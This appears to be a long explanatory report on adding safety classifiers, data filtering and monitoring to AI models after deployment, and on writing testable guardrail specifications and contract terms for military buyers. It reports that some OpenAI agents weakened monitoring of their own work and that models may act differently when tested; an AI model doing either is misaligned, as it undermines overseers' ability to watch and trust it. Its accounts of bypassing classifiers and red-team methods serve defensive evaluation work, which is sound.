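|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fault | 10 | 10 |
| Testing and certifying the product again | 5 | 290 |
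| Changing products already sold | 0 | 400 (100 units, 4 hours each) |
| Retraining users | 0 | 300 (150 people, 2 hours each) |
| Total | 15 | 1,000 |

The late fix costs 1.5 times as much as the early one for the website and 100 times as much for the equipment, even though the programmers do the same work.

Changing hardware that has already been built adds a cost for every unit sold, as with the first 58 F-35s. If the fault is in software that the manufacturer can update remotely, it can avoid most of that cost, as Tesla did. But a remote update reduces only the cost of installing the fix, and the regulator still questioned whether Tesla's update had worked.

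The cost of recertification depends on how much of the product the change affects, and it is about the same whether the maker has sold ten units or a thousand. Repairing the MAX's sensor alert was a small, separate job, and the FAA certified the repair within months. Changing MCAS meant reconsidering how the aircraft flew, how pilots would respond and what else might fail, and investigators found further safety problems in the process.

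Retraining can be a problem even for customers willing to pay for it. In 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines because there were too few simulators. A company can distribute new software much faster than it can build simulators and schedule pilots to use them.

The hardest cost to estimate is the loss to customers who rely on the old behaviour. Southwest wanted pilots who could fly both the 737 MAX and the older 737, so a safeguard that made the MAX behave differently would have reduced the aircraft's value to the airline even if Boeing had installed it for free. Such customers may resist a retrofit or ask for compensation. Remote updates can make the problem worse, because every customer may have to adjust to the new behaviour at once.

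## Which safeguards can be added to an AI model already in use?

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once, without rebuilding any hardware. It loses that ability if it hands over the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without the company.

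How late a safeguard can come depends on where it sits.

| Safeguard | Adding it after release | Who must cooperate | If the customer holds the weights or runs the model offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Only by training a new model | The vendor, and customers willing to switch models | Keeps working, because it is part of the weights |
| Later safety training | Possible, as a new version of the model | The vendor, and anyone who runs their own copy | Works until somebody retrains the model |
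| Classifiers | Possible, sometimes within days | Whoever runs the servers | Works only if the holder installs them and leaves them on |
| Account and access controls | Possible and quick | Whoever issues the accounts | The holder decides who gets access |
| Logging and human review | Possible, but only for future use | Whoever runs the servers, and a customer willing to let reviewers read its work | A device can store records, but reviewers see them late, if at all |

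### Classifiers

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

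To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without changing the model itself.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

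Determined people did better than the automated attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to beat a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the test, but said that on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. A company can monitor users and update classifiers in this way only if it still runs the model.

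In an earlier trial, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged an answer. The error was in the software around the classifier rather than in the classifier itself, so anyone who adds a classifier to a model already in use needs to test the whole installation.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computation. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of the model's internal calculations into a score for how harmful the conversation looks. The model does these calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

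The probe screens every conversation. In a month of live traffic, it passed about 5.5 percent of them to a second classifier that uses more computing power, and the system then combined the two scores. The researchers compared this design with the older one and with two intermediate versions. They counted a tester's method as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

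| System | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. The 87 percent drop in refusals it reports is measured from the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. In the direct comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and both intermediate versions refused less. The saving in computing is far larger and matters most to a customer with little computing power to spare, such as one running a model on a device in the field.

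Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging, but it is not a miss rate, because a person who finds one weakness can reuse it. The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and instructions for making a weapon are often recognisable from the text alone. A classifier for OpenAI's surveillance ban would probably do worse, even if it were well designed, because a forbidden search of phone records can look exactly like a permitted one.

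### Filtering the training data

A company can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this safeguard lasts. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about risky biology. A keyword list picked out suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of these and kept the harmless ones. The stricter filter, which used only the keyword list, removed about 8 percent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

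The filtered models scored about as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions about the missing biology. The researchers then retrained them on that material in steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly using a batch of examples. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance when the test ended after 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps.

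A plausible explanation is that later training leaves the knowledge in the model and only teaches the model not to use it. Retraining can then bring the knowledge back quickly, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

Even harmless retraining can undo a safeguard added after a model's initial training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking, a leading method of later safety training, quickly lost its effect. The filtered models' scores did not change. Organisations routinely retrain models on their own documents, so a customer that holds the weights could accidentally remove a safeguard.

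Filtering also has weaknesses. A filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it in a document. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood every attack. The researchers also note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think attackers would find it harder to collect good material, because the dataset and tests used in the research cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might stop an individual, but not a government that held the weights.

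Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It removed specific scientific knowledge, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, it could do little to enforce limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, which use general skills such as searching records and recognising objects in images. A military buyer wants those skills for permitted work too.

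Above all, filtering has to happen before training. A buyer that asks for it after signing is asking the vendor to make another model.

### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a commercial model in October 2026. It was preparing to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the later training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

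Moonshot then measured the effect using its own test, in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 percent for the released model.

The cut therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still usually succeeds. The previous model scored 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the upgrade added far more hacking ability than the cut removed.

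The effect was small, probably for two reasons. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. And K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model had already learned a great deal before the cuts. The results don't show which reason mattered more, or how quickly somebody could restore the missing 9.5 points by retraining the model.

Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, not to make the model harmless. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said that open models help defenders check old code that seldom gets a security review. The model scored 65.7 percent on an ordinary coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, so the cut evidently did not ruin its general programming ability.

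### Accounts, logs and reviewers

Access controls limit who can use a model, and for what. A company can add them quickly because it only has to change a setting on its own system. OpenAI's exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could work this way if OpenAI can tell which office each account belongs to.

They can also make other safeguards more selective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and let only trusted users, such as a biodefence laboratory, connect it to a database of the knowledge it never learned. This depends on the company controlling the connection, because anyone with their own copy of the model could attach any database they liked.

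Logging is just as easy to switch on, but if the parties agree to it six months after deployment, nobody will be able to check the first six months. Someone also has to read the logs, and for classified work that person needs a security clearance and the customer's permission. A record achieves little without such a reader, as with Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

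On a hosted service, every request passes through servers the vendor controls, so the vendor can apply a new classifier to those requests without customers installing anything. Adding a rule to an existing classifier might take days. A new design takes longer to introduce safely. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, ran theirs in the background on live traffic for a month to see how many requests it would refuse.

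Downloaded weights are ordinary computer files. People can copy them, share them and run them on machines with no internet connection, and the developer has no list of where the copies are. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was weaker than its best American rivals, completing on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the rivals.

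According to TechInformed, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the comparison, but the public versions have them on. Moonshot could add similar protection to its own hosted service. But it released K3's weights after the assessment, and no classifier it adds now will reach downloaded copies. The October cuts don't affect those copies either, because K3.1 Pro is a separate set of weights.

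A vendor keeps more control when it delivers weights to one government customer than when it publishes them. It knows who has them, and a contract can limit copying and require the customer to install updates. But the customer still has to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, would have needed help from the Pentagon or its cloud providers to make Claude Gov's monitor block requests.

A customer that runs its own copy of a model can also run its own classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier with written rules for which harmful requests to block and which legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism and defensive analysis. It could in principle run on a disconnected network. Such a classifier suits a customer that wants to restrain its own staff, but is much less useful to a vendor that wants to restrain the customer, because the customer can switch it off.

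### Settling the architecture first

Suppose a buyer and a vendor sign a contract without agreeing on a maximum miss rate for the safety classifier. Six months later they settle on 1 percent, but the classifier in use misses 3 percent. If the vendor hosts the model, it can improve the classifier on its own servers. If the buyer runs the model in its own data centre, the vendor can supply a better classifier, but the buyer has to install it. If the model runs on 500 disconnected devices, someone must also carry the update to each one, and the last device may run the old classifier for months.

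The parties can therefore leave a threshold open and still enforce it later, as long as the system has a place to apply it and someone has the power to do so. Both depend on the deployment architecture, meaning where the model runs and who controls the servers. If the parties leave the architecture open too, they may agree on a suitable threshold that nobody can apply.

Hosting a model is also easier to reverse than handing over its weights. A vendor that hosts the model can hand over the weights later, once both sides know more about the risks, but a vendor that has handed them over can never be certain of getting every copy back. So if the parties can't agree on the architecture before signing, hosting is the safer way to start. OpenAI's cloud-only term has this advantage, whatever its weaknesses as a limit on autonomous weapons.

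Military buyers have good reasons to want their own copy of a model. A hosted model doesn't work where communications fail, and a vendor that can add a safeguard overnight can also interrupt an operation, as Pentagon officials feared Anthropic might. As a compromise, the buyer could run the model in its own data centre, test each update from the vendor and install it within an agreed time. Updates would take longer than with a hosted model, but neither side could change the system without the other knowing. A disconnected device can't receive regular updates, so its safeguards need to be ready before delivery.

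### What can weaken a safeguard later

Replacing the model can disable a safeguard that depended on the old one. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system uses the internal calculations of the model it guards, so a new model needs a new probe. A separate classifier is easier to carry over, because it works on the text of the conversation. But a more capable model may give more dangerous answers when the classifier misses something, as Moonshot's jump from 33.3 to 81 percent suggests, so a previously tolerable miss rate may be too high.

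AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also interfere with safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring of their work.

Pressure from customers is probably more common. A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a cut-off. Suppose a cut-off of 60 out of 100 misses 2 percent of forbidden requests and blocks 1 percent of permitted ones. Raising it to 80 might block only 0.2 percent of permitted requests but let through 10 percent of forbidden ones. An engineer can make that change in minutes, and the customer would notice only that the system had become more helpful.

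A vendor can sometimes reduce refusals without weakening protection. Anthropic's 2026 design refused less than the older one and was also harder to beat. But improving a classifier takes research, so a vendor in a hurry to please a customer is likely to move the cut-off instead, which takes almost no work.

The complaints may also be justified even when a service wrongly blocks very few requests overall. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 500 of a million requests, or 0.05 percent, and 400 of those 500 come from biologists who sent 10,000 requests in total. The service would then have wrongly blocked 4 percent of the biologists' requests. A vendor that controls the accounts can check who the biologists are and set a looser cut-off for them alone.

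## What would a testable guardrail specification contain?

An engineer can loosen a classifier in minutes, so a buyer needs a written standard to check it against. The UK AI Security Institute, a government team that tests advanced AI models, advises developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to start from their usage policies. For example, a rule against carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. Developers should also state whom they are trying to stop and what they are assuming.

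A tester needs more detail than that. The table gives an invented example of a specification for a narrow ban on using a system to follow an American's movements.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Using phone, vehicle or payment records to work out where a particular American has been, with 20 forbidden and 20 permitted examples |
| System under test | The versions of the model and classifier, the classifier's cut-off, and every route through which people can reach the model |
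| Test material | 299 forbidden and 2,000 permitted requests, which the tester writes and keeps secret |
| Maximum error rates | A miss rate of 1 percent and a false-block rate of 0.5 percent |
| Confidence | 95 percent for both rates |
| Tester | A laboratory named in the contract, with security-cleared staff |
| Retest | After any change to the system, a new group of users or a confirmed miss, and otherwise every six months |
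| Result of failure | No new users until the system passes; after two failures in a row, no location data in the system |

### Which conduct, on which system?

A one-sentence ban leaves the tester to guess where the limit is, so the specification needs examples of permitted and forbidden requests close to that limit. For example, it might forbid using phone data from a broker to find everywhere a named woman in Ohio went in May, but permit the same request about an army supply truck.

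The parties could sort the 40 examples separately before signing. If the buyer's lawyers call six of them permitted and the vendor's lawyers call the same six forbidden, they have found a disagreement that would otherwise have come up during a dispute.

The specification has to name the whole system because a safeguard may not cover everyone who uses the model. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing only the public product would not have revealed that gap in coverage.

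The parties also need to agree on what counts as one miss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2. Four of 328 test prompts produced an answer that was judged more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers were bad. The rate per answer matters to a buyer because users receive answers, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. In nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials.

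### Who writes the test?

The tester should write the test requests and keep them secret, because a vendor that has seen them can train its classifier to catch them, and the result will be little evidence of how the classifier handles other requests. NIST, the US standards institute, already does something like this in a voluntary programme that gives models "blind data" to process, according to Defense One (2026). The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test whether a model refuses forbidden requests.

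Test requests are harder to keep secret when the vendor hosts the model, because they pass through the vendor's servers, where its staff may be able to read them afterwards. The tester would need new requests for every retest, or at least enough new ones to see whether the system does better on the old ones.

The UK institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Few organisations are likely to have both the technical skill to do this and the clearances that classified work requires.

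A buyer can't yet settle all this by citing a standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST hopes that good evaluations will inform purchasing decisions, but it says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" and that benchmarks can't meet every aim. NIST later published statistical methods for estimating accuracy and its uncertainty, which it tried on 22 language models. Neither publication specifies what miss rate a buyer should demand. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes all safeguard testing, even simple automated tests of refusals.

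### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of forbidden requests. Its chance of catching one randomly chosen request is 1 − p. If the results are independent of each other, its chance of catching n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a safeguard that misses a share p must have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

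For a miss rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 requests and the safeguard must catch all of them. If the parties allow one miss, they have to add the chance of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the test grows to 473 requests.

| What the test must show | Confidence | Misses allowed | Requests needed | Chance that a safeguard with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
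| Miss rate below 1% | 95% | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| Miss rate below 1% | 95% | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| Miss rate below 1% | 99% | 0 | 459 | 63% |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 95% | 0 | 2,995 | 5% |
| Miss rate below 0.01% | 95% | 0 | 29,956 | Almost none |

The last column shows why a vendor might prefer the longer test. A safeguard ten times better than the contract requires would still fail the 299-request test by chance about one time in four. It would fail the 473-request test, which allows one miss, about one time in twelve.

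A pass at 95 percent confidence means that a safeguard with a miss rate of 1 percent or more would have passed at most one time in twenty. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

A contract that only counts errors can pass a safeguard whose true error rate is too high. If it allows 10 misses in 1,000 requests, a safeguard with a true miss rate of 1.5 percent will pass about 12 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent requires a limit of 4 misses in 1,000. Likewise, showing that the false-block rate is below 0.5 percent requires that the system block at most 4 of the 2,000 permitted requests in the example.

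All these figures assume independent requests. Testers often write a few templates and vary the details, and a classifier that catches one version tends to catch the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. If a tester writes 300 requests from 30 templates and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the test is equivalent to about 158 independent requests. With no misses, it would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 1.9 percent. The correction is approximate, but a specification that requires 299 requests without mentioning templates makes it easy for the vendor or tester to reach that number by varying a few templates.

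Very rare failures require impractically large tests. Showing a miss rate below 0.001 percent would take nearly 300,000 independent requests. Kaur argues that, beyond some point, a buyer should stop asking for a bigger benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### What the error rates mean in a month's work

Suppose the system passes, and its true miss rate is 1 percent and its true false-block rate is 0.5 percent, the maximum allowed for each. Its users send a million requests a month, of which 100 are forbidden.

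| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Permitted | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |

One forbidden request gets through. The system also blocks about 5,000 permitted ones, so under 2 percent of the blocked requests are forbidden. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each block, the work takes about 425 hours a month, or nearly three full-time jobs. Reviewers would see about 50 permitted requests for every forbidden one and might well stop reading carefully.

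Lowering the false-block rate would help them far more than lowering the miss rate. At a false-block rate of 0.05 percent, about the refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its classifiers against weapons of mass destruction, the system would wrongly stop 500 requests. The reviewers' work would fall to about 50 hours, and one in six blocked requests would actually be forbidden. Cutting the miss rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would stop less than one more forbidden request a month.

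The balance changes if forbidden requests are common. If an office sends 10,000 of them a month, a 1 percent miss rate lets 100 through. The buyer and vendor therefore need to estimate how often people will try to break the rule, and before deployment they can only guess.

### When to test again, and what failure means

A change to the model, the classifier or its cut-off should trigger a new test, because the old result was for a different system. A new group of users should also trigger one, since they may ask for different things. The UK institute recommends regular reassessment even when the vendor has changed nothing, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

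The specification also has to limit how many times the vendor can retake the test. A safeguard with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-request test by luck. If the vendor can take ten tests, each with new requests, and has to pass only one, that chance rises to 40 percent. One solution is to require the vendor to explain in writing what it has changed before it can retake the test, and to make each retest longer.

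Failing the test needs a consequence that both sides can accept. If the only consequence is shutting down the whole system, a buyer that depends on it will look for reasons to call the test unfair. Keeping location data out of the system until it passes would remove the risk in the example while still letting people use the model for other work.

### Why passing is not proof

Most people who get a refusal will try again in different words, but a test of fixed requests records only the first attempt. Suppose each rewording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. A user who tries 69 of them has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even though the system meets its 1 percent limit on every attempt. In practice the user's chance may be higher, because users learn from each refusal.

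Test requests are also not a random sample of real ones. Suppose a tester writes all 299 requests in English, but one in ten real forbidden requests is in a language the classifier can't handle. The system could pass the test without a miss and then miss 10 percent of forbidden requests in use.

Kaur compared two widely used public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The harmful requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most real queries are harmless and should look different anyway. Kaur notes that the right comparison would be with real attacks, but no large public collection of those seems to exist.

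A trial on real work can give the buyer a false-block rate but not a miss rate, because few users will type forbidden requests, and those who get an answer have no reason to report it.

A model might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) and says such awareness may be more common than the company believes. This would matter less for a separate classifier, which only scores text, than for a safeguard that relies on the model's refusals.

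### How hard is the safeguard to beat?

In December 2025 the UK government reported that safeguards were improving, but that every system its AI Security Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to ask how much effort a bypass takes than whether one is possible.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Experts write a set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team, a group hired to beat the safeguards, tries to get the model to answer those requests. The developer grades the answers from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model) and records how long each person took. This gives a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

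A contract could turn this into a limit. In an invented example, the parties might agree that none of five testers may get more than 2 of 20 forbidden requests answered within 40 hours. The limit means little unless the testers try hard, so Clymer and colleagues would pay them well for each success and hire people with no stake in the company. The developer would train its safeguards on the testers' requests only through the process it uses to fix weaknesses in normal use.

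A tester who sends 100 requests and learns from each reply has run one trial, as Kaur points out, so the buyer can't count those as 100 of the 299 independent requests. But the buyer can still learn a lot from one good attempt. Suppose a team beats 90 percent of weak safeguards but only 10 percent of strong ones. If it fails to beat a particular safeguard, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that learning as much would take about 4,400 fixed requests for a harm that appears in one request in a thousand. If the team instead beat 85 percent of strong safeguards, the buyer would learn much less from its failure.

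To know which kind of team it has hired, the buyer needs to test the team on systems whose quality is already known. If the team can't beat a deliberately weakened version of the classifier, its failure to beat the real one isn't evidence that the real one works.

The people in a military office may also be more capable than the attacker Clymer and colleagues modelled, a novice working alone with less than $30,000 who might give up if the safeguards wasted enough time. Intelligence analysts have legitimate access, colleagues to share tricks with, and paid hours in which to try them. A 40-hour limit that might be enough for the novice is only one working week for an analyst.

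### Monitoring the system in use

Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working for as long as the model is in use, and give the developer a month to fix any serious weakness or restrict access. They tested this deadline in a simulation in which someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. The risk took about three months to pass the limit, because the simulated attackers were novices who needed time to do anything dangerous. Clymer and colleagues admit that a month is arbitrary and that their approach suits slow harms better than quick ones. It would therefore be less suited to a search that reveals where someone lives, which does its harm in seconds.

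Monitoring also means searching records of past use, though a search can miss serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search that year for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a fourth because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked some. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four cases and no others as serious.

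A buyer could therefore ask for very large searches, at least where machines do most of the reading. But the specification has to define which records the search covers, because the first search did not include the fourth case. Anthropic was also entitled to read these transcripts, while a vendor with a classified customer may not be able to read any.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

Engineers who work on dangerous equipment often write a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, as quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check.

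For the ban on following Americans, the top claim might be that the system will rarely help anyone do so. It would rest on several others:

- The test requests resemble what users would really ask.
- The system in the test is the same as the one in use.
- The red team was at least as capable as the users.
- The vendor will find and fix new weaknesses before they do much harm.
- Nobody will switch the safeguards off.

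The 299-request test doesn't support any of these claims by itself. Writing the claims down lets the buyer see which ones rest on measurement and which on someone's opinion. In the example that Clymer and colleagues give, much of the evidence is "expert assessment", including the evidence that the requests are representative. Expert assessment may be the best evidence anyone can get, but the buyer should know before signing which claims depend on it.

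### What METR could see

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a real example of this kind of argument. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and less because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public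 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for a reason that would no longer apply once Anthropic released a more capable model. A buyer who read only the conclusion and METR's agreement might have felt reassured without knowing this. Whoever writes a safety argument should therefore state which of its claims would still hold after an upgrade. The risk that some would not is another reason to retest after each upgrade.

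The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but a contract shouldn't rely on the vendor choosing not to use such powers.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

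In November METR published two assessments based on much more non-public information. They concerned a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers outside Anthropic still could not check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Even people who had seen all the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

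A pass-or-fail test on a few hundred requests would leave less room for interpretation than either of these questions. But in a military contract, the vendor and the government could each withhold information from the tester. The tester should at least be free to publish whether the system passed, which version was tested, and whether anyone withheld important information.

### Trying to specify "mass domestic surveillance"

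The ban in the worked example is fairly easy to test because a single request for a named American's past locations can break it. OpenAI's red line against mass domestic surveillance is much harder to specify, although its amended contract avoids part of the problem by leaving out the word "mass".

After a break-in at a military base, an investigator might request a list of the phones that were near a certain building between six and eight in the evening. Someone compiling a list of people who attend political meetings might send the same request with a different address. A classifier that sees only the request has to block both or allow both, and testing it on more requests would not change that.

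The records of many requests might reveal more. Suppose 50 analysts each look up 40 people a day for 20 working days. Each analyst looks up 800 people, which would not break a limit of 1,000 per account, but together they could have looked up 40,000. Only someone who can combine the records from all 50 accounts would see the total.

A specification could therefore require a monitor that counts the people whose data is obtained across accounts. In an invented example, it might alert a reviewer when one office, without an approved case number, has obtained data on more than 5,000 different Americans in 30 days or looked up the same American on ten different days. A tester could hide simulated surveillance programmes in a copy of the records, counting each programme as one trial, however many requests it contained. If the monitor found all of 59 independent programmes, the tester could be 95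 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of similar programmes.

The monitor would raise many false alarms. The Pentagon employs millions of Americans, and a personnel office that uses the model to arrange medical appointments would quickly pass the limit of 5,000. The parties could exempt such offices, but then someone could run a surveillance programme from one of them. Exemptions for particular kinds of data, such as payroll and medical appointments, would be harder to abuse.

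Counting Americans is difficult too. A phone identifier does not reveal its owner's nationality, and finding out could require looking up more personal information than the original search did. The monitor would also miss work analysts did outside the model. For example, they might use the model only to write a search program, then run it on another computer where the vendor keeps no records.

Even complete records would leave some questions for a person to decide.

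| Question | What the records could show | What someone would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it "mass"? | The number of different people whose data an office obtained | How many people are too many |
| Is it "domestic"? | Addresses and, in some datasets, citizenship | How to treat people of unknown nationality |
| Is it "surveillance"? | How often the same people appear, and over what period | Whether searching existing data counts, and whether repeated searches amount to monitoring |
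| Is it forbidden? | The stated purpose, the case number and who approved the search | Whether the purpose is genuine and the legal authority covers it |

The parties can settle some of these judgments in advance. For instance, they could agree that searching existing data counts as surveillance and that the monitor should treat anyone with an American address as an American. But whether a stated purpose is genuine will still depend on the facts of each case.

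Exceeding a limit in this specification would therefore require a person to review the case, but would not establish that the Pentagon had broken the ban. An office might have a good reason to obtain data on 6,000 Americans, while another could follow a single journalist and stay below every limit. Testers can measure whether the monitor raises an alarm when it should, how many false alarms it raises, and how long reviewers take to respond.

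## Which contract terms would make a specification binding?

A buyer and a vendor can agree on every number in a guardrail specification and still ignore it, unless the contract makes use, payment and expansion depend on the test results. The table gives model clauses for six terms that would help. Its figures are invented, and the tester is the laboratory named in the specification.

| Term | Model clause |
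|---|---|
| No use before the test | The buyer will not give the system operational data or tasks until the tester certifies in writing that the version for delivery has met every limit in the specification. |
| Payment and expansion by milestone | The buyer will pay the last 40 percent of the price when the system passes. The vendor will open no more than 200 accounts until the system passes again on requests modelled on those users' work. |
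| Audit and log access | Both parties will keep every request, answer and block for 24 months. The tester's cleared staff may read any of these records, and will tell both parties about any forbidden use they find. |
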